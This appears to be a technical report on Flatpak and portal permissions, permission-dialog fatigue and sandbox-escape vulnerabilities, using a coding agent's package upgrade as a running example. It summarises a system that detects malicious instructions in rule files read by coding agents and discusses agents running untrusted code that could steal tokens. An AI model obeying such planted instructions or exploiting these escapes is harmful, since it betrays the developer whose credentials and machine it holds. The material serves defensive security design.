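PulseAudio gives a program either full access to the audio system or none, but the newer sound server PipeWire can let an application play sound without letting it record, as ocrete (2020) pointed out in *Bouzas*, a comment on an article about PipeWire. Yet in August 2026, *Announcing Sovereign Tech Agency Investment in Flatpak* (Sebastian, Kateryna and Cade, 2026) still listed the connection between speaker and microphone access among Flatpak's limitations.

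Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is providing €508,640 for work on Flatpak until the end of 2027. Part of the money will pay for a static permission to connect to PipeWire, a policy for deciding which audio devices each application can use, and a portal for changing those decisions. An application will therefore need the static permission to reach the sound server, while the portal will determine whether it can use the microphone.

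Snap offered a separate permission for playback, and 40 of the Snap packages in Dunlap and colleagues' sample switched to it from the combined permission during the ten months observed. A packager can make that change by editing the manifest, whereas Electron's file picker required changes to the framework itself. If this difference holds more generally, narrower static permissions may reduce excess access sooner than new portals do, although they give the user no say at the time of use.

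Lack of labour is another cause of the delay. Sebastian and colleagues write that development slowed because the work requires specialists and Flatpak's few maintainers are overstretched. Wick reported in 2026 that proposed features sat unreviewed for months or years.

### The network

Since no portal grants network connections, an application that needs to contact even one server has to hold `share=network`.

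This permission also lets sandboxed applications reach services that other programs offer on the same computer. Linux App Summit's *The Future of Flatpak*, slides from a 2025 conference talk, explains that this happens because Flatpak runs applications in the host's network namespace, the kernel's separate view of network interfaces and connections. The slides give the example of AusweisApp, the program for Germany's electronic identity card, which offers a service on localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. All applications can contact that service, whether or not its developers intended this.

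Many services on a developer's computer, such as a test database, a half-finished website or a debugging tool, may accept connections from localhost without a password because the developer assumes only their own programs can reach them. That assumption fails once an agent with full network access runs code from newly downloaded packages.

The work funded in 2026 is meant to close this gap with static permissions. Sebastian and colleagues plan separate scopes for the host, the local network and the internet, and limits on ports, the numbers that distinguish services at one address. Vovk and Wick add in *Flatpak Next* that applications will be able to combine the scopes and that the port limits will apply to localhost. A video player could then stream from the internet without being able to reach the identity card service or the family's printer.

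The plan does not include asking the user about each connection. This is sensible for desktop applications, because a web page can load material from dozens of servers and few people could judge a list of their names.

For the sample task, however, the planned scopes are too coarse. An agent with the internet scope could reach the package registry, GitHub and a server that collects stolen tokens, so the scopes would protect the developer's local services but not the token. Some agents therefore ask about individual hosts, as the code editor Zed does. Developers are better able than most users to answer such questions, since a build usually contacts few servers and the developer may recognise their names.

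### Flathub's answer to its critics

*Response to flatkill.org* (TheEvilSkeleton, 2021) quotes the best-known version of a criticism almost as old as Flatpak, which claimed that almost all popular applications on Flathub could write to the home directory and that the sandbox was a lie. TheEvilSkeleton, who maintains several packages on Flathub, partly agreed, but noted that Flatpak now blocks access to the folder where it stores changes to permissions. This prevents an application with write access to the home directory from changing its own permissions, but not from editing `.bashrc`.

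Others have defended the sandbox as protection against accidents and bugs. In LWN's *Distributors entering Flatpakland* (2022), a discussion on a Linux news site, one commenter complained that Flatpak silently grants whatever an untrusted packager requests. Another, atnot, replied that packagers rarely turn malicious and that a sandbox is a poor defence against those who do. Malware could pose as a file manager, for example, and request all files with apparently good reason. atnot saw flaws in honest programs as the more common danger. That is a fair account of what sandboxes are for, but it doesn't justify broad permissions, because an attacker who takes over an honest program through a malicious document gets all of that program's access.

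ejona86 (2024), in *GNOME 46 puts Flatpaks front and center*, called the result "security theater". A reply in the same discussion argued that free software has nobody who could order every project to change on the same day, so the sandbox can only tighten step by step. ejona86 accepted the gradual approach but objected to how software stores present it. Only an expert can tell whether a set of permissions is safe, and an update may change the set. In practice, then, users are trusting the publisher and the reviewers, not the sandbox.

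Blaede explains in *Flathub Safety* that human reviewers check each new application's static permissions and that submitters must justify broad ones. Under Flathub's *Improved build validation*, a reviewer must also approve any update that adds or removes a static permission before users receive it. Automatic checks reject some requests, including those for unfiltered access to D-Bus. Flathub describes exceptions to these checks as temporary and tells packagers not to use language models at all when requesting them.

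The rules on portals may be getting tighter. In March 2026 a developer quoted Flathub's submission requirements in *Flatpak request for Zordeer* (2026). They say an application must use a portal instead of a static permission if a suitable portal exists, is widely supported by desktops and covers the application's needs. The developer replied that access through the document portal was not enough for this type of application, and asked whether any portal could grant an ordinary file system permission instead. The rule allows this objection, so reviewers still have to decide which needs a portal covers.

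Software stores also warn users, but not always helpfully. In *Why did adding notification support in my app label it potentially unsafe?*, a developer had added extreme weather alerts to a weather application. Flathub changed the application's label from "Probably safe" to "potentially unsafe" because it contacted the notification service directly instead of using the notification portal. The label gives the developer a reason to switch to the portal, but users learn little from it about the actual risk of a weather alert.

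Users can also change static permissions with Flatseal, which *Breaking the Mold* (Sharma, 2026) recommends to those who want more control than the packager's choices give them. They then decide what to allow, but they also have to find out what each application needs. Someone who removes a permission may discover only weeks later that the application needed it to save files.

Fedora, a Linux distribution, runs its own Flatpak catalogue. According to OSnews, the Fedora and GNOME developer Michael Catanzaro set out conditions that Flathub should meet before Fedora considers switching to it. One is that Flathub phase out holes in the sandbox except where this is fundamentally infeasible.

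The planned entitlements would give reviewers more to check. At present every Flatpak application can contact every portal. With entitlements, a package would have to declare in advance that it uses certain portals, and a reviewer could question a calculator that declares a portal for controlling other windows. Sebastian and colleagues expect this to make more powerful portals possible, for example for accessibility tools. An entitlement would only make an application eligible to request access to a user's data.

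Vovk and Wick also propose rethinking static permissions in a successor to Flatpak, but give no timeline. Applications from catalogues that the user trusts could run without confinement, and everything else would always be completely sandboxed. This would be easy to explain to users, who currently see programs described as sandboxed even when those programs can rewrite their shell's startup file.

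### Which parts of the sample task would become permanent

Flathub would probably reject a coding agent. Its requirements exclude command-line utilities and describe broad development tools as generally ill-suited to the sandbox, and it accepts those tools only with their original developers' support. But anyone can publish a Flatpak elsewhere, and a packager who wanted the upgrade job to run without interruptions could cover all seven needs with static permissions.

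| Need | Static permission | What else it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | `filesystem=home` | The rest of the home directory |
| Package registry | `share=network` | All other servers and local services |
| Package cache | `persist=.npm` | Nothing, as the agent gets its own cache |
| File with the token | `filesystem=~/.npmrc:ro` | The token, to every program in the sandbox |
| Sibling repository | `filesystem=home` | The rest of the home directory |
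| Container socket | `filesystem=/run/docker.sock` | Root access to the machine |
| Push to GitHub | `share=network`, `socket=ssh-auth` | Logins to any server that accepts the user's SSH keys |

The npm cache has the best solution, which is Flatpak's `persist` option. Flatpak gives the agent an empty `.npm` folder where npm expects one and stores the folder's contents in the application's private data. The first installation takes longer because npm has to download everything again, but the agent can't access the user's own cache and the user doesn't have to answer a permission prompt.

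The project and the sibling repository are the most likely to be covered by a broad permission, because the packager can't know where a developer keeps them. Access to the home directory then exposes the token too, although nobody decided to let the tests read it. The cache would also no longer be separate, since `persist` has no effect once an application can access the real home directory.

The push to GitHub shows a better way to handle a secret. `socket=ssh-auth` connects the sandbox to the SSH agent, a program that holds the user's keys and uses them to log in without revealing them. Code in the sandbox can't steal the keys from the agent, but while it is running it can log in as the user to GitHub and other servers.

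The job may not need access to the container socket. If the developer starts the database beforehand, the tests only have to connect to it on localhost. Flatpak's planned per-port limits would suit this well, since permission to use one port would let the tests reach the database without giving them control of the container daemon.

A desktop application has a fixed purpose, so the packager of a video player can work out which files it needs. The packager of a coding agent would have to anticipate every job that any developer might give it, and each job would run with the static permissions required for all of them. Portals don't solve this on their own, because npm, Git and the test runner don't call them.

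The harness can avoid the problem by setting permissions for each command. It could give the installation command access to the registry and the token, then run the tests with neither. Both sets of permissions would be static in that they apply from the start of the process, but they would last minutes instead of years. The harness would also have to tell npm not to run the packages' installation scripts, which would otherwise execute downloaded code while the token was available.

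Someone still has to decide what each job needs, and the expert's method of removing a permission and trying again can be automated. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates it to detect malicious instructions in the rule files that coding agents read from a repository. A language model first translates the file into a list of the permissions it requests. The agent then does a task with all of those permissions, and again with one removed. If the results pass the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file as suspicious. In the evaluation, it caught all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Each file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average.

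For the upgrade job, such a test would show that the agent doesn't need most of the home directory. It might also rule out access to the sibling repository, because a capable agent could manage the upgrade without looking at how the team did it before, even though the developer would rather it looked. It would keep access to GitHub only if the tests checked for the pushed branch, and Shi and colleagues require tests to cover publication when the task asks for it. If the tests start their own database, they will fail without the container socket, so the method would class the socket as necessary. The socket is also the most dangerous permission on the list, so a person still has to decide whether the upgrade is worth the risk.

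## Repeated dialogs for screen sharing and remote control

On a Wayland desktop, an application cannot record the screen or control the mouse just by declaring a static permission. Redondo (2025) notes in *Configuring Portal Permissions in Plasma* that even programs outside a sandbox must use the portals for both. So people who have never installed a Flatpak see these dialogs too, and some have to answer the same one many times.

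### How the three portals ask

A screen cast is a continuous video stream, so the application first opens a session with the screen cast portal. It requests monitors, windows or both, and then calls the Start method. The desktop shows a dialog where the user picks what to share, and the application receives a stream of that monitor or window.

The remote desktop portal works similarly, but the application requests input devices and can add a screen cast. According to Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*, an application that doesn't specify devices requests all available types. Once the session starts, the application can press keys and move the pointer without asking the user again. This gives it far more power than a video stream does, because a program that can type can open a terminal and run commands.

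Screenshots don't need a session. Flatpak's *Screenshot* describes an interface in which the application makes one call and receives the address of an image. The application can ask the desktop to let the user adjust the picture first, but by default it doesn't.

When a user chooses a window to share, the choice itself grants access, as it does when they choose a file. Remote control and non-interactive screenshots leave the user little to select, so their dialogs are closer to yes-or-no questions.

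### One click, several dialogs

A Firefox user had to choose a window twice to share it. Mozilla explained that on Wayland, Firefox had to go through the portal once to get the screen preview for its own sharing prompt and again to share the screen. A Firefox developer, ng, pointed out that users could also choose different things in the two dialogs. Firefox 111 fixed the problem. In *Screen and window sharing over webrtc*, another Firefox user went through three portal dialogs before a video call showed their desktop.

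Chromium asked twice for a different reason. Its sharing window has separate tabs for screens and windows, and it sent the portal a separate request for each. The portal accepts both in one request, according to the source code of Electron, the framework built on Chromium. Electron has switched to a method that combines them. Chromium also used to show its own selection dialog before the portal's. Grulich (2020), in *Improve screen sharing with PipeWire on Wayland*, called that dialog useless because Chromium couldn't access the screen and so had nothing to show in it.

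The problem persisted after these fixes. In *Double prompt to select display when launching screen sharing in XWayland applications*, e.insafutdinov (2024) reported two dialogs in Slack and Zoom but one in Firefox. The reporter blamed XWayland, which runs older X11 programs on a Wayland desktop, but another user later saw two dialogs in Chrome running directly on Wayland. Ubuntu's separate system for access prompts has also shown double prompts.

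A user of ScreenConnect, a remote support program, reported the largest number of dialogs. *Linux client repeatedly opens GNOME Remote Desktop permission dialogs and ignores restore_token* describes about eight each time the viewer starts. The user recorded the D-Bus messages and found that the program opened a session, sent one key, such as Shift, closed the session and opened another. GNOME showed a dialog for each session.

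In most of these cases, the portal showed one dialog per request, as designed, but the application made several requests for what the user considered one action. A coding agent's harness could easily repeat this mistake, since one installation command needs access to the network, the package cache and the token.

### The permission store

The permission store spares users some of this repetition. According to xdg-desktop-portal's *The Permission Store*, the store has a table for each portal that needs one. Each entry records what a particular application may do with a particular resource.

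| Table | What it records |
|---|---|
| `documents` | Files an application can reach, and its rights to each |
| `devices` | Yes, no or ask for the speakers, microphone and camera |
| `location` | The permitted accuracy and the time of last use |
| `notifications` | Yes or no |
| `background` | Whether an application may run without a window |
| `inhibit` | Whether it may block logout, user switching, suspend or idle mode |
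| `desktop-used-apps` | The program the user last chose for a type of file or link |
| `flatpak` | Whether an application may update itself |

The portals don't always ask the user when an entry is missing. They allow notifications and all forms of inhibiting unless the user has refused, but an application that wants to run in the background has to wait for the user's answer. For opening files and links, the portal counts how often the user has picked the same program. Once the count reaches a threshold, three by default, the portal can skip the dialog and open that program.

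That rule works for choosing a mail program, where a wrong guess does little harm. It would work poorly for a coding agent's commands, because three quick approvals may mean that the developer has stopped reading the requests.

Stored answers are also hard to see. Flatpak's *Permission Store* explains that the store does not interpret the text in its entries, so a settings page needs separate support for each kind of permission. KDE's Plasma desktop had no such page until version 6.5. Before then, Redondo writes, grants would "disappear into the void". The new page shows which screens and devices an application can use in restored sessions, and lets the user revoke that access. For requests such as screenshots, users can choose between "Ask Once", the default, and "Always Ask".

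"Ask Once" saves refusals too. In *How to re-trigger Screenshare permission prompt under wayland?*, a user accidentally clicked Deny in Flameshot, a screenshot tool, and could not find a setting to undo it. Flameshot's *Wayland Help* gives a long D-Bus command for this situation.

Stored answers can also cover more programs than the user intended. Programs outside a sandbox don't always have an application identifier, and the store can hold the user's answer for them under an empty name. One Flameshot user posted a script that sets the screenshot permission to "yes" for that empty name, so other unidentified programs can use the permission too. In release 1.21.0, from January 2026, the portal developers improved the detection of programs outside sandboxes and made their camera permissions separate again, according to Flatpak's release notes.

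### Restore tokens

A simple "yes" isn't enough to resume a screen cast, because the portal also has to know which window the user picked. Stavracas Neto, in *Introduce screencast session restore*, added a mechanism for this:

1. The application requests persistence when it selects its sources. Mode 0 keeps nothing, mode 1 lasts while the application runs, and mode 2 lasts until the user revokes it.
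2. The user picks a monitor or window and decides whether the application may restore the session later.
3. The desktop's backend describes the choice in its own format. The frontend stores the description under an unpredictable token and gives the application only the token.
4. The next time, the application sends the token with its request. The frontend deletes the stored permission and passes the description to the backend.
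5. If the backend finds the same monitor or window, sharing starts without a dialog. Otherwise the user has to choose again.

Each token works once, and the application receives a new one when the restored session starts. A copied token therefore stops working once the application has used the original. In mode 1 the token exists only in memory, and the portal revokes it when the application disconnects from D-Bus.

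This saved permission is much narrower than a general permission to record the screen, but it depends on the application's cooperation. ScreenConnect requested mode 2 and received a valid token each time, but never sent one back. KDE Connect, which turns a phone into a mouse and keyboard, had relied on an exemption for unsandboxed programs. When KDE removed the exemption, users had to approve KDE Connect's access after every boot until both the program and the portal supported restoring the permission.

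The matching can also fail. *Xdg-desktop-portal-kde source picking issues* describes a case in the recording program OBS. If a user sets up three window captures, closes the windows and restarts OBS, three identical dialogs appear. Asking again is right, but the dialogs don't show which capture each one is for.

Some desktops have handled tokens incorrectly. A reporter in KDE's *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots* observed that GNOME and KDE both seemed to reuse the same token. Szczygieł (2026), in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked*, found a worse fault in Plasma 6.6.2, where an application still received a working token after the user unticked the box that allows restoring.

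Even a correct restore skips the dialog that would have alerted the user to the recording. KDE shows a notice when a restored remote control session begins, but the one a user quotes in *Remote control requested* mentions only "An application", without the name that anyone who didn't start the session would want to know.

Other portals are still adding persistence. A user who shares one mouse between computers complained in *Make "Input Capture Requested" permission persist* about having to approve the mouse-sharing program after each reboot. The input capture portal gained persistent sessions in April 2026.

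### Allowing remote control in advance

Restore tokens don't help someone who is away from the computer and has never approved the session. A user in *Remote control requested* wanted to connect to a Linux machine with TeamViewer, but someone had to be sitting at that machine to click the button in the permission dialog. Others had to leave a game to answer the same dialog. X11 games were a particular problem because XWayland did not keep the permission.

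KDE's *implement a secondary permission system* proposed letting users answer in advance, and KDE has since merged it. The user runs a command such as:

`flatpak permission-set kde-authorized remote-desktop org.kde.krdpserver yes`

The command adds an entry to KDE's own table in the permission store, so the named program can start remote control without a dialog. It also works for programs that don't come from Flatpak. If a program has no identifier, the user can put an empty name in the command.

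This entry grants much broader permission than a restore token. A token brings back one earlier choice, whereas the entry allows all the program's remote control requests, and the empty name extends this permission to any unidentified program. Any unsandboxed program can also run the command. A KDE proposal on screenshots, *Add initial confirmation, even for noninteractive screenshots*, warned that applications might similarly give themselves permission by editing a configuration file.

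Plasma 6.4 has an even broader option that lets X11 programs control the pointer and keyboard without prompting the user. It helped people in the forum thread, though one of them would never have thought to look for it under the settings for legacy programs. Turning it on for one game gives every other X11 program the same control.

KDE has also shortened the dialog. In *Remote desktop session with share screen*, a developer reported that Plasma 5.24 let the user select a screen, while 5.27 chose one automatically and showed only a notice that it would share screens and input. With two monitors, the desktop might pick the wrong one. The newer dialog takes fewer clicks, but it turns the selection back into a yes-or-no question.

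### Screenshots, from every time to once

Starting with GNOME 41, users had to click "Share" for every screenshot they took with a tool other than GNOME's own. Flameshot's developers got so many complaints about this that their help page asks people to complain to GNOME instead.

GNOME 43 replaced this with a single question and saves the answer in the permission store. borgmanJeremy (2022), in *Take Screenshot on Gnome without Prompt*, tracked the change for Flameshot, and Stavracas Neto explained in the same thread that later screenshots would need no dialog. A user in *Screenshot permissions* wanted the old question back, at least for some applications, because the new grant was permanent. The old dialog had let people see each picture before sharing it.

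GNOME also rejects permission requests from any application whose window is not in focus. The rule keeps background programs from interrupting, but a screenshot tool started by a keyboard shortcut may have no window, in which case its first request fails without the user seeing anything. People in the thread got around this by having the shortcut open a terminal that ran Flameshot, although the terminal sometimes appeared in the screenshot. The focus rule was still blocking Flameshot in January 2026 (Lane, 2026, *flameshot cannot take screenshots on 25.10*).

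KDE, by contrast, for years didn't ask the user at all before a program took a screenshot. Moe (2024) reported this as a bug in *Using Portal to acquire Screenshot does not require user approval*. In KDE's *Wayland screencopy should make a popup, requesting access from the user*, the developer Nate Graham recalled that KDE's own screenshot tool had once shown a prompt and that everyone hated it. He argued that security isn't real if it drives people to turn it off. This is a fair objection to a prompt for every screenshot, but a weaker one to a single prompt the first time a program takes one.

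In 2026 Wick listed simpler prompting for screenshot applications among the new work on portals. Release 1.21.2, from May 2026, lets applications select the target of a screenshot, which may be part of that work. Simpler prompting would help with failures like Lane's, but it wouldn't address the complaint that one approval lasts forever.

### What researchers have measured

Nearly all the evidence about portal dialogs comes from users' and developers' reports. These show that repeated dialogs happen, and often why, but not how common they are, because people who have no trouble rarely write to a forum. The ScreenConnect trace is the closest to a measurement, but it covers one program on one person's computer. Nobody appears to have measured how often Linux users see portal dialogs or how carefully they read them. *Failure of sandboxing* (epa, 2025) warns that retrofitted sandboxes create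 prompts that users learn to ignore, but this is a reader's opinion on a news site.

Researchers have studied phones and browsers much more closely. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the permission lists that Android then showed before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

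These numbers are for permission lists shown at install time, so they are relevant to Flatpak's static permissions and the safety labels in software stores. They don't measure how many people would ignore a screen sharing dialog, which appears in the middle of a task and often requires a selection.

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied how applications access protected resources while running. For a week, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android that recorded each use of a protected resource, producing 27 million data points. About three quarters of the requests came when the application was not visible to the user. In interviews afterwards, at least 80% of the participants said they would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

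The phones didn't prompt for these requests, so the study measures what people wanted, not how they respond to dialogs. Two of its findings still apply to portals. There are too many requests to ask about each one, and people judge a request partly by what they are doing when it happens.

A single remembered answer doesn't account for that second finding. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and another group of colleagues followed 131 people and trained a classifier to predict their decisions from the context and their earlier choices. The classifier was right 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking only on first use. This suggests that "Ask Once" is not a complete solution, although the result comes from phone applications and may not hold for desktop ones.

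In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's habituation to repeated warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, participants saw permission warnings as they installed applications on their phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

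Users are likely to become habituated to portal dialogs, since the dialogs look much the same each time. Changing their appearance could backfire, though, because a familiar look helps users recognise that a dialog comes from the desktop. A high approval rate, such as the one Anthropic reports for Claude Code, doesn't prove habituation by itself, since most of the requests may deserve approval.

*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to interrupt people less. A model in Chrome predicts when a user would probably not grant a website's request, and Chrome then shows a quieter prompt instead of the full one. The model's precision was above 99% on data from more than 20 million prompts, and most of the 13,100 people surveyed were comfortable with the change. The method suits websites that want to send notifications, which users can easily do without, but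 a build that needs a package will fail if nobody notices the request.

### When to ask at all

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, start from two principles. A system should save the user's attention for decisions with severe consequences, and it should avoid interrupting the task with security questions where it can. They then choose among four mechanisms in order:

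1. If the user can easily undo the action, or it is merely annoying, the system allows it and lets the user find out later which application was responsible.
2. If the user starts the action or can alter it, a trusted control such as a file chooser grants the access.
3. If the access is more serious and can wait for an answer, the system shows a confirmation dialog.
4. If the application needs access without waiting for the user, the system asks at installation, as a last resort.

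Felt and colleagues applied this scheme to smartphone permissions and expected it to reduce the number of warnings, but their evaluation was preliminary. The portals mostly follow the same order. Notifications are on unless the user refuses them, the file chooser and the screen cast dialog give access to what the user selects, and non-interactive screenshots need a confirmation. KDE's advance permission for remote control belongs to the last group, since there may be nobody at the computer to answer.

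### Counting questions in the sample task

The number of questions in the upgrade job depends on whether the harness prompts for needs or commands. Suppose the agent uses one command to read each of the 60 project files and another to change it. It also runs the package installation four times, reads the sibling repository with five commands, runs the tests ten times and pushes once. Each test run starts the database container, and the harness stores nothing between commands.

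| Need | Questions if asked once | Questions if asked per command |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | 1 | 120 |
| Package registry | 1 | 4 |
| Package cache | 1 | Same 4 commands |
| File with the token | 1 | Same 4 commands |
| Sibling repository | 1 | 5 |
| Container socket | 1 | 10 |
| Push to GitHub | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 140 |

If the harness asked separately about each resource an installation uses, as Chromium did with screens and windows, the total would rise to 148. Of the 140 questions, 120 concern project files, whose edits the developer can undo. The 11 about the container socket and the push would appear among 129 others, in a window where the developer had already approved dozens of similar requests.

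Under Felt and colleagues' approach, the developer would choose the project folder and add the sibling repository in the same step. The agent would get its own package cache without a prompt. Access to the registry and use of the token wouldn't need a prompt either if a broker outside the sandbox added the token only to requests going to the registry. The developer would then make one selection and give two confirmations, one for the container socket and one for the push.

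The push can wait until the developer is back at the keyboard, so the harness doesn't need to interrupt anyone. It should hold the request until someone can answer, and avoid a rule like GNOME's focus rule. If it rejected a request because the developer was looking at another window, the job would fail for no reason the developer could see.

Access to the container socket is harder to settle with one question. The first test run uses the old library, and each installation may bring in different code, so an approval given at the start of the job would cover programs that weren't there yet. The harness could borrow from restore tokens and tie the approval to the exact set of installed packages. With four installations, the developer might then have to answer five times, and would probably know no more about the new code the fifth time than the first. Starting the database before the job would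 avoid all five questions.

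## Security flaws in the portals themselves

Every Flatpak application can send messages to the portals, whatever permissions its package declares. The portals run outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, so a bug in one can give an application everything the sandbox should withhold. Between 2021 and 2026, Flatpak's developers fixed at least four portal bugs that let an application escape the sandbox completely. None of them depended on a user approving too much, and stricter packaging would not have prevented them.

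Bugs of this kind often make the portal a confused deputy, a privileged program that a caller tricks into using its access for the caller. Suppose an application cannot read the user's SSH key but can ask a service to copy a file. If the application names a file that is a link to the key, the service copies the key. The kernel allows this because the service has permission to read the key, and nothing in the operation shows that the service is acting for an application that does not.

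Any broker runs this risk, because its job is to do things that its callers cannot do themselves.

### Three ways out of the sandbox

CVE-2021-21261 was a bug in the Flatpak portal, a service separate from xdg-desktop-portal. Applications use this service to start some of their own processes in a new sandbox with the same or tighter restrictions (Arch Linux, *CVE-2021-21261*, 2021). Chromium does this for the processes that handle web pages, so that a malicious page that takes over one of them gets less access than the whole browser has.

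An application can set environment variables for the new process. These are named settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. The vulnerable portal also applied them to programs outside the sandbox, including `flatpak run`, which sets up the new sandbox. `flatpak run` trusted certain variables, so a malicious application could use them to run any code outside the sandbox. Versions 1.8.5 and 1.10.0 fixed the bug by no longer applying the caller's variables to programs on the host.

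CVE-2024-32462 involved the background portal, which lets an application ask to run in the background and specify the command to start. McVittie (2024), in *flatpak CVE-2024-32462*, explains that this looked harmless because the command had to exist inside the sandbox. But when Flatpak called bubblewrap, it put the application's command straight after its own options, and if the command looked like another option, bubblewrap treated it as one. An application could therefore change the settings of its own sandbox and run code outside it.

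Flatpak fixed the flaw with a small change, putting `--` before the application's text to mark the end of the options. Bubblewrap had supported this marker since version 0.3.0, and every supported version of Flatpak already required that version or later. As a further precaution, xdg-desktop-portal stopped letting Flatpak applications create launcher files for commands that begin with a dash.

In this case the user may have answered a permission prompt, since an application needs permission to run in the background. But someone who lets a chat program keep running after its window closes has not agreed to let it leave the sandbox.

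CVE-2026-34078, which the security company Codean Labs found during an audit, was another flaw in the Flatpak portal. An application that starts a new sandbox can list files and folders to make visible in it, and the portal accepted these as paths. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078* (Solar Designer, 2026), a path could be a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) controlled by the application. `flatpak run` followed the link on the host and mounted its target. Every Flatpak application could therefore read and write arbitrary files on the host and run code outside the sandbox. Version 1.16.4 fixed this by replacing paths with file descriptors.

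OSV's *CVE-2026-34078* (2026) rates this bug's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2021-21261* (2021) rates the older bug's at 8.8. Both scores are based on the assumption that an attack needs no action from the user.

In all three cases, text from inside the sandbox reached a program whose developers had expected it to come from the user. The text also had a legitimate purpose each time, so the portals could not simply refuse it. Users could protect themselves from the 2021 and 2026 bugs by turning off the Flatpak portal, but this stopped some applications from working properly.

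### Why a path is an unstable name

Wick (2026), in *How Hard Is It To Open a File?*, explains the problem behind CVE-2026-34078 with a privileged service that should open files in only one folder for its caller. The caller has three ways to get it to open something else:

1. The path can contain `..`, which means the parent folder. The service can work out where the path leads and reject it if that is outside the permitted folder.
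2. Part of the path can be a symbolic link that leads outside. The service can resolve all the links before it applies the same test.
3. The caller can change the folders after the test. It might replace an ordinary subfolder with a link just before the service opens the file. The path is still the same text, but it now leads to the user's SSH key.

Developers call the last of these a time-of-check to time-of-use race. More careful checks on the path cannot remove it, because what is at that path can change after any check and before the service acts.

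File descriptors avoid this weakness. A descriptor keeps referring to the same file or folder even if someone renames the original, deletes it or puts a link in its place. The `O_PATH` flag lets a program get a descriptor without opening the file's contents. A service can therefore get a descriptor, examine the object it refers to, and then use that same object.

A descriptor also helps against the confused deputy problem, because a caller can pass one only for something it can access. The document portal already relies on this when an application registers a file without a dialog. A path doesn't show that the caller has access, since a program can name a file it can't access. Wick's rule is that nobody should pass a path when calling a privileged process.

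When a service has to accept a path, it can open a folder that the caller does not control and follow the path from there one step at a time, getting a descriptor at each step and resolving any links itself. Flatpak's developers now do this with `glnx_chaseat`, a function from GNOME's file-handling library libglnx. A developer can set it to fail if the path leaves the starting folder or contains any link.

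### Replacing paths along the whole chain

Flatpak's developers had known about these dangers for years and had created libglnx because of them, but they still missed CVE-2026-34078. Wick attributes this to how the portal developed from an older tool.

`flatpak run` was originally a command for people to type. Users chose the arguments themselves, so the code accepted paths on the assumption that the caller was legitimate. The Flatpak portal, added later, turned an application's request into a `flatpak run` command and executed it. This exposed code written for a trusted user to an untrusted application, so every assumption in that code about the caller became a possible vulnerability.

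A better check in the portal would not have been enough, because a path that the portal had checked could lead somewhere else by the time bubblewrap mounted it. The developers therefore had to pass the folder's file descriptor from the portal through several functions in `flatpak run` to bubblewrap. This meant changing the code at every stage and adding options, such as `--ro-bind-fd`, that take a descriptor instead of a path.

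The race condition returns if any step uses a path instead of a file descriptor. For example, Linux's traditional mount interface accepts only paths. A program that must use it can sometimes compare the mounted folder's device and inode numbers with those of the folder its descriptor refers to, but this detects a switch only after it has happened.

Libraries cause the same problem. The file functions in GLib, the basic library beneath GNOME's programs, accept only paths, and Rust's standard library is also built around them. A developer can handle descriptors correctly in their own code and still call a library that opens a path internally. Wick concludes that anyone writing this kind of system code has to audit every library it depends on, or do without them. Either would be a lot of work for Flatpak, which has few maintainers.

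The fix also broke applications. Wick's conference slides list Steam, GNOME's web browser Epiphany and all Chromium-based applications among them, and according to his article, the affected programs would not start. Debugging and fixing the regressions took a week. The lessons listed in the slides are more and better tests, more manual testing and releasing on a Monday.

A commit message in AlmaLinux's *import UBI flatpak-1.16.0-9.el10_2.1* explains one of the regressions. An application can start a new sandbox with an empty `/app`, the folder that normally holds the application's own files. Flatpak used to make the original files available in a different folder in that case, but the new code omitted this step until a one-line fix restored it.

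Linux distributions then had to add the fix to the older versions they ship. Debian (2026) first had to add libglnx changes to its package. On 30 June, twelve weeks after the flaw became public, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34078* (2026) still listed at least three long-term releases, 20.04, 22.04 and 24.04, as vulnerable.

### What else the audit and later reviews found

The Codean Labs audit found several other problems in Flatpak, most of them also involving files and paths. One let any application delete arbitrary files on the host. Wick's slides report similar results for xdg-desktop-portal.

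One of those was in the trash portal, which moves a file to the trash at the request of an application that can access the file. In *xdg-desktop-portal GHSA-rqr9-jwwf-wxgj*, McVittie (2026) explains that an application could request this for its own file and then replace the file with a link, so that the portal trashed something else on the host. The fix again used descriptors, and Ubuntu (2026) describes it as replacing a GLib function that had allowed the race.

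The file chooser portal also failed to validate file names properly, which could expose files on the host that the application had no right to reach, according to OffSeq's *Red Hat Security Advisory* (2026). The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and exploiting it again requires no action from the user, although OffSeq found no evidence that anyone had done so. Fedora packaged the fix, version 1.22.1, in June 2026 (LinuxSecurity, 2026). Grant by selection is supposed to limit an application to the files that the user picks, and a bug like this removes that limit without changing anything the user sees.

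In August, *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities* (McVittie, 2026) announced ten more fixes. Eight concerned links or paths that led to the wrong place, and one of these allowed another full sandbox escape, through the folders where applications keep their data. None of the ten descriptions mentions a portal. The fixes suggest that path handling is a weakness of Flatpak as a whole, and that portals inherit it when they call the older code.

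More people were looking for flaws in 2026, so the number of fixes that year does not show that Flatpak was getting worse. McVittie credits Wick with finding five of the ten flaws. Wick complains in his slides about worthless AI-generated security reports, but adds that language models now also find real problems.

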